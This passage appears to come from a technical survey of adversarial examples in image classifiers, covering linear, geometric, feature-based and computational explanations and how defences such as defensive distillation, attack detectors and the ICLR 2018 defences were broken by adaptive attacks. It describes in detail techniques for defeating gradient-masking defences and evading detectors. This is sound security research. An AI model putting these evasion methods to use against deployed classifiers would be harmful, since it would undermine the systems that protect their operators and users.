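Their argument starts with a single unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the sum goes from w·x to w·x + w·η. As in FGSM, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full ℓ∞ budget ε in the direction that raises the sum. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the sum grows by

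ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each pixel separately, so it does not tighten as pictures get larger, while the effect on the unit keeps growing. The table works this out for ε = 0.01 (about two and a half brightness steps) and m = 0.1. It also gives the typical effect of moving each input up or down by ε at random, assuming that all the weights are the same size.

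| | 784 inputs (an MNIST digit) | 150,528 inputs (a 224 by 224 colour photograph) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change, εmn | 0.784 | 150.5 |
| Random change, εm√n | 0.028 | 0.388 |
| Ratio, √n | 28 | 388 |

A network for larger pictures would normally have smaller weights, so the effect of an adversarial change grows more slowly with n. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the change moves the larger unit by about 10.9 instead of 150.5, which is still fourteen times the effect on the smaller one. Whether or not the weights shrink, the adversarial change has √n times the effect of random noise.

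This explains why training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on digits with random noise added, and their error rates on FGSM examples were 86% and 90%, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. The argument also explains why simple models are vulnerable, which extreme non-linearity cannot explain. At ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a 99.9% error rate in softmax regression, a linear classifier with one output per digit. Under the same attack, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, had an error rate of 55.4%, and its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

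The best evidence against the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019). Most image networks are piecewise linear functions, whose slope is constant within each region of the input space and changes at the region's edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to locate every such change along a straight line between two pictures. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas it would stay within one if the network behaved linearly around the picture. In one set of tests on a normally trained network, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction.

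Many small linear pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the way and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that adversarially trained networks have up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary networks for the same change in input. If too much linearity caused adversarial examples, the adversarially trained networks should have been less linear.

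The εmn calculation still holds despite these results. Small changes to many inputs do add up, and a single FGSM step could not fool most ordinary networks if the initial slopes were a useless guide. But the calculation proves only that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, not that it causes them in deep networks. The measurements suggest that making networks less linear would be the wrong remedy.

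### High-dimensional geometry

Another possible explanation is that even a few errors in a high-dimensional space are bound to be close to almost every input, so the network need not have any particular flaw. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial problem that they could analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

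A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without a mistake. A modified PGD attack then returned the point to its own sphere after each step, so that every altered point still belonged to its class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

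A theorem explains the pattern. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The errors are furthest from everything else when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, so a cap that covers even 1% of it must reach nearly that far down. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. To double this distance, the error rate has to fall to about one in 600,000.

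The theorem holds for every classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. On this problem, a classifier can therefore become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Looking for signs of tampering is also hopeless, because nearly every error is a short distance from some correctly classified point.

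More data could remove the errors altogether. A simpler network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution when it had an unlimited supply of training points. When it was trained on only a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that shape its boundary were wrong. Even when training started from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss even if the worst case gets worse.

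*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres problem that needs only a modest number of training examples, which is a further reason not to treat the spheres as proof that adversarial examples are inevitable. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of random points on a sphere of radius r are about r√2 apart. Linking all points closer than a suitable threshold therefore joins the points on the inner sphere into one dense cluster and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. Standard networks have great difficulty finding a solution this good.

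### Do the geometric limits apply to real pictures?

Unlike points spread evenly over a sphere, digits and photographs fill their space unevenly. Gilmer and colleagues examined how much this matters on MNIST. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most and treated the 1% of digits on the far side as hypothetical errors. The average digit was 6.59 away from this region in ℓ2 distance. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The shape of the data would therefore allow errors to be about five times further away than they are, so something else must account for the difference.

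Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and a class to which it assigns at most half of all possible pictures. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, on a scale where a perfectly even spread gives 1. Then a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

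1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a class of pure random noise, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the formula gives 99.97%. A change of that size is tiny for a CIFAR-sized picture, because the two furthest corners of the space are 55.4 apart. But the result depends heavily on U. If each of the 3,072 values could vary over only half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, more than ten times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Real photographs are also concentrated in a small part of the space, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The guarantee is weaker still for ℓ∞ budgets, because ε must then be below 1.

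Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels is not harmful in itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but the theoretical limit changed only because distances are longer in a larger picture. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, and doubling the width of the digits doubled the ℓ2 change needed to fool them. CIFAR-10 pictures have nearly as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

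Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the limit on density with the assumption that a smooth function generates each picture from a list of d random numbers. As a vector, the list has a typical length of √d, but a much shorter step can carry most lists into the region of another class. Because the function is smooth, that step changes the picture only slightly. From this they derived an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier. How tight the limit is for photographs depends on how smooth the true function is, and nobody knows that function. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric approach to convolutional networks with random weights, before any training.

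*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) points out that people seem to classify pictures robustly with few errors, which suggests that the geometry of pictures does not rule out robust classification.

On the spheres, errors on legitimate inputs were the whole problem, but *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) suggests that the data's geometry accounts for only a small part of it on another task. The experiment used a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data, and attacks still found glaring mistakes almost everywhere. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attack to pictures that the task could really produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of those that remained lay near the true boundary between classes, where people struggle too.

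### The link with random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) connects adversarial examples with the mistakes that networks make on noisy pictures. In the simple case where the boundary near a picture is flat, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value crosses a boundary at distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ), because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary counts. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes a mistake 1% of the time, the boundary is then 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 from the picture. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. A network that is 99% accurate under this noise therefore has an error about 24 times closer to the original than the noisy pictures are.

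Ford and colleagues found that even networks trained on noise make errors around most CIFAR-10 test pictures, so a few difficult pictures cannot account for the errors. In Kindermans and Staats's task, adding Gaussian noise in training reduced adversarial errors about as much as restricting the attack did. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained networks on a different kind of noise, which helped very little. The link between errors under noise and adversarial examples is useful because errors under noise are easy to measure, but it doesn't explain why networks make those errors.

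### Features that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and so helps to predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each picture within the budget to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already proved a theorem about a simple case with both robust and non-robust features.

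Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If some of these features are so faint that a small change reverses them, the network will still rely on them, and an attacker can exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building two new kinds of training set.

For the "robust" dataset, they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then took each training picture x, started from a different picture chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer produced almost the same output as it did for x. They gave the result x's label. The features this network uses should then predict the label, while anything else in the starting picture should be unrelated to it. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained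 new networks on each dataset, without adversarial training, and tested them on the real test pictures.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

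Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. This is well below what adversarial training achieves, but the control dataset gave no such improvement.

The other kind of dataset contains pictures that appear to have the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
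3. Run PGD for 100 steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the picture to the target class.
4. Store the altered picture with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these pairs only, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, and a larger budget.

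| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. CIFAR-10 lists birds, cats and deer in that order, so every training picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, and every picture of a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would classify real cats as deer and score close to zero on the test. The new network could learn to recognise cats only from the tiny changes that PGD had made to pictures of birds. Since it recognised real cats, these changes must contain patterns that also appear in real pictures of cats. If the changes had only exploited accidents in the first network's weights, they would have matched nothing in unaltered pictures, and accuracy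 would have been no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Another control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also made the next-class pictures using an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on those pictures labelled 5.8% of test pictures correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class in the list. PGD could not easily insert another class's features within so small a budget, so the new network learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

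### Are all adversarial examples features?

The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper later in 2019. Gabriel Goh estimated how much visible information had leaked into the dataset with random labels, and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection applies less to the next-class dataset, because its visible features point to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks, and found that a new network could learn nothing useful from them. Such examples exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

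*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results from both sides of this exchange on CIFAR-10. Training on altered pictures gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels. When the examples were made not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

They then measured how common each type is. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked how far the adversarial change shifted the average prediction of those four. If the shift was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, they called the example an "adversarial bug", meaning that it was essentially an accident of the attacked network. The table uses this threshold and counts only successful attacks.

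| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every attack on an ordinary network manipulates features that similar networks share. This result only covers the attacks that PGD finds, and bugs may still exist at large budgets, where features are easier to exploit. Bugs are also fragile, since 86% of examples made not to transfer went back to the correct label after the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts that are common in training, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label.

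Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features should be called features at all. They built datasets using Ilyas and colleagues' first method and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches or to remove noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier worked on top of what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative score among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

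They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim more than it refutes it, because that claim was about networks trained with labels, and such training favours shortcuts that work on new pictures.

Li and colleagues' other, more damaging criticism came from using AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks built around Auto-PGD, to retest networks trained on robust datasets. At the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. It was lower under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and networks that learned without labels had almost no robustness. Crawford and colleagues found robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Because most of the successful attacks still manipulated features, they suggest that the new networks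 had relearned non-robust features from pictures meant to exclude them. Fragile patterns in the data are therefore a cause of adversarial examples, but cleaning the data is not enough to remove them, because a dataset does not determine which features a network will learn from it.

### Computational limits

Even if a robust classifier exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it, finding it might take an infeasible amount of computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a two-class problem of this kind. They proved that no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages over many examples can learn to do robustly better than guessing. Gradient-based training uses data in nearly this way.

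Later in 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their new problem, the ideal classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs. The proof drops the restriction to averages and relies instead on a standard assumption in cryptography. A pseudo-random generator expands a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from true randomness, and a learning problem can be hard for the same reason.

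Such a problem would be hard for ordinary learning too. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the construction therefore also gives each input a faint signal that encodes its label. Ordinary training finds this signal and reaches perfect accuracy. An attacker who can make only small changes to the input can erase or reverse the signal, leaving the classifier with only the intractable part. The signal is effectively a non-robust feature, so the two explanations are compatible. Networks would fail because they rely on fragile features, and computational limits would prevent them from learning anything better.

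This explanation is weak in that it relies on artificial problems. Nobody has shown that recognising everyday objects involves a hidden cryptographic problem, and human vision is some evidence that it does not. Computational difficulty can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes learning problems in which every classifier has adversarial examples, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find those of a suitably chosen classifier. So far, this too has been shown only for constructed problems.

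### What the explanations predict about transfer

If networks all resemble the linear classifier for their training data, an adversarial example should cause many of them to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with examples made for a deep network. When softmax regression and the deep network both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the prediction, although shared features would also produce it.

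The geometric explanation gives a weaker reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between networks. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem limits how far away the errors can be but not where they are, so two networks could each have errors near every picture without sharing any. However, Fawzi and colleagues proved, under their smoothness assumption, that some adversarial changes transfer between classifiers with low error rates.

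If the feature explanation is right, networks should share adversarial examples to the extent that they learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures made with one ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between different designs trained with labels but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways, which is the opposite of what we would expect if transfer depended only on network design.

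Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests at 8/255 also fit this explanation, since hardened networks that no longer use fragile features should make poor surrogates for ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues' opposite result at 16/255 is harder to reconcile with it, unless the larger budget lets an attacker manipulate features that both kinds of network use. Crawford and colleagues use transfer to decide what counts as a feature, so their figures cannot settle the matter.

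The computational explanation predicts only indirectly that adversarial examples transfer between models. If every efficient learner has to rely on the same weak signal, reversing that signal will fool all of them.

### What they predict about the cost of defence

On the linear account, defence is difficult because robust networks are hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers make networks nearly linear because such networks are easy to train, and that their own attempts with more strongly nonlinear units fitted even the training data badly. But a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a robust function, so the account does not explain why a successful defence should reduce accuracy. Hardened networks have also been found to be more linear, which makes the account a poor guide to why defences reduce accuracy.

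If networks were already close to the geometric limits, a defence would help only if it also reduced ordinary errors. The MNIST comparison suggests there is plenty of room for improvement on simple images. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the limits are much tighter for more varied images, but they cannot calculate them without knowing the true distribution of photographs.

A defended network has to ignore non-robust features, which help it classify ordinary pictures, so it will tend to lose clean accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues' network did when it fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. It also gets less usable information from each picture and should need more training pictures, which agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' separate argument that robust learning takes more data. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable. In one example from Ilyas and colleagues, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust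 classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

Bugs appear to be easier to remove than features. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of bugs among successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was still below 1%. The average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.013, or about three brightness steps, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about thirteen. A defence that seems to have almost no drawbacks may therefore have removed only the bugs, and a test at a very small budget would not reveal this.

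The computational explanation allows for the worst outcome for defenders, since no feasible amount of training gives any robustness on Bubeck and colleagues' problems. CIFAR-10 is clearly not like that, because adversarial training already gives some robustness there. A milder version could still hold, in which defenders can achieve some robustness but no more, however much data they collect.

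## Why did most defences fail against stronger attacks?

Many defences proposed from 2015 onwards stopped the attacks of their day without removing the adversarial examples. They made the network's gradients useless to attackers, an effect called gradient masking, but attackers who searched in another way could still find adversarial examples within the same limit on changes to the image.

### Defensive distillation

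The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted from a method for shrinking networks. It alters the softmax, the formula that turns a network's logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1. A high temperature pushes all the probabilities towards the same value. The defender proceeds as follows:

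1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Relabel each training picture with that network's probabilities. A badly written 7 might become "60% seven, 40% one".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these softer labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to produce a smoother function that would be less sensitive to small changes. They tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few values, at most 112 per picture, using 100 pictures with nine target labels each. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the finished network ran no slower. The only substantial extra work was training two networks instead of one.

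Papernot and colleagues also found that the distilled network's gradients had almost disappeared. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of smoothness, but Carlini and Wagner traced it to rounding. Training at temperature T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1. In one comparison, the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

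Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct label a logit of 5 and two other labels logits of 1 and 0. The correct label's probability is 0.976, and the slopes of the cross-entropy loss along the three logits are −0.024, 0.018 and 0.007. A distilled network might give logits of 500, 100 and 0. The second label's probability is then e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, while the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probability to zero, all three slopes become exactly zero, and the attack stops at its first step. Yet the order of the labels and the boundary between them are the same as in the ordinary network.

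Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation in July 2016. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they shrank the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the network to give their chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST pictures by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their new attacks, which use differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, succeeded on every picture under all three norms they tried. With random target labels, distillation raised the average ℓ2 change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 is only about a third of the largest ℓ2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

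The distillation temperature T had no effect on how far adversarial examples were from the original inputs. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to about 0.5% at T = 100, but over the same range the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. Distillation also failed against transfer, since examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence fooled the distilled one too. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

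### Ten ways to detect an attack

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five gave no extra robustness against an attacker who knew about the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

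Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to flag adversarial examples. On MNIST, they caught about 98% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack when it wasn't designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner then treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label and attacked the classifier and detector together. This succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Attacks like this, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, are called adaptive attacks.

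The strongest detector used dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and rejected any picture whose predictions varied too much from run to run. It still caught 60% of the examples from the eleventh-label attack. A tester who stopped there would have reported a partly successful defence. Carlini and Wagner found that their objective varied too much in size for gradient descent to handle. They replaced it with the average loss over several fixed random versions of the network, which raised the attack's success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change pictures about five times as much as before, but people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

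Good results on MNIST also did not reliably carry over to other data. One detector measured how typical a picture's internal features were of its predicted class. It nearly doubled the change an attacker needed on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the way the defence is built. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the defenders had chosen.

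| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Result in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | Single-step attacks only | 0% |
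| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | Over 95% for the best version | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Most rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but the attack on cascade adversarial training used half that, and those on the input transformations and Defense-GAN were ℓ2 attacks. The third defence is a detector, and its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

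**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 turns another zero into a one. The slope is zero between these jumps and undefined at them, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the pixel. An attacker can still push pixels across the jumps, and the network behind the encoding is as easy to fool as before.

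Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to run the real defence forwards but compute the gradient backwards through a smooth function that resembles it. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. If a defence cleans up the picture before classifying it, the output is close to the input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the picture unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over a long run. On thermometer encoding without adversarial training, the defenders' own attack had left 50% accuracy, while the new attack left 1% with half the allowed perturbation.

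**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make a random choice each time they classify a picture. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so an attack that follows a single sample keeps changing direction. But a picture that fools the network under most of the random choices is still an adversarial example, and an attacker can find one by averaging the gradient over many samples, as Athalye's group had done for the 3D-printed turtle. Averaging ten samples per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which drops random units. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye's group ran one and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

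**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation before it classifies. The gradient through the loop is the product of the slopes at every step. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, the result is about 10⁻³⁰ of the original, and if each doubles it, the result is about 10³⁰ times the original. Either result is useless for choosing how to change the picture, even though the loop itself may barely alter it. PixelDefend, which searches for a more probable picture close to the input, failed once attackers ran the loop as usual but left it out when computing the gradient.

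Defense-GAN replaces the input with the nearest picture that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator itself can produce adversarial examples, about one and a half times as far from the originals as those for an undefended network. A perfect search for the nearest picture would leave these examples unchanged, but the real search is imperfect and often changes them enough to undo the attack. The attackers therefore used their approximate gradients instead and succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy is partly due to this flaw in the defence's implementation.

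Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, close to what Mądry and colleagues had found in their own tests. Cascade adversarial training, a variant that relies on single-step examples, which take less computation to generate, also performed as its inventors had reported. However, they had reported only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

Adding a defence to adversarial training could even make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it had never learned to withstand a strong one.

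### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients. Each would be impossible, or very unlikely, if the attack were working properly.

1. Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps. Extra steps allow a better search, so an attack that does worse with them has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, transferred examples left 67% accuracy, while the defenders' white-box attack left 80%.
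3. An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures. Such an attacker could swap the picture for one of another class, so every classifier should fall to 0%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so 100,000 of them shouldn't beat a useful gradient.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small budget permits is also permitted by a larger one.

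These checks take little effort, but a defence can pass them and still be weak. Mądry and colleagues had run all the relevant tests on their adversarially trained networks. The second sign still appeared later in their MNIST network, when a random search under an ℓ2 budget fooled it far more often than PGD did.

### Why one attack is enough

Defenders have to show that no attack can succeed, and a single working attack is enough to prove them wrong. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal in their 2019 guidelines. A hundred failed attacks make it less likely that a defence is broken, but without a proof, the next attack may still succeed. A published defence also stays the same while attacks improve.

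Athalye and colleagues argue that making attacks slower does not make a network more robust. In their view, two networks are equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both, even if it takes ten seconds per picture on one and one second on the other. They also consider it meaningless to limit attackers to fewer than several thousand steps. One of the attacks on Defense-GAN took 50,000 steps per picture and finished in under a minute.

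A successful attack refutes a particular claim about a particular network. It doesn't show that the idea behind the defence is worthless. A better version might help, but it would need its own convincing test.

### Better tests and more failures

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Defenders should state a threat model, attack the complete defence with an attack designed for it, try at least one method without gradients, double the number of steps to check that the attack has stopped improving, and plot accuracy as the budget increases until accuracy reaches zero. They should also release their code and trained networks, because seven of the ten detectors had come without code, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence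 could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences did not satisfy them all.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose evaluations included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, with tools that were already well known.

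The usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten some earlier defence. One of the thirteen defences combined several networks through an error-correcting code. Its originally reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure is close to the third warning sign, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture grey. The cause of these high figures was an unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials at the end of the computation. Tramèr and colleagues removed it and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts then brought it below 5%.

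Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the loss jump. With adversarial training added, its inventors had reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture at each of 100 steps. Their attack took two million gradient passes per picture and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

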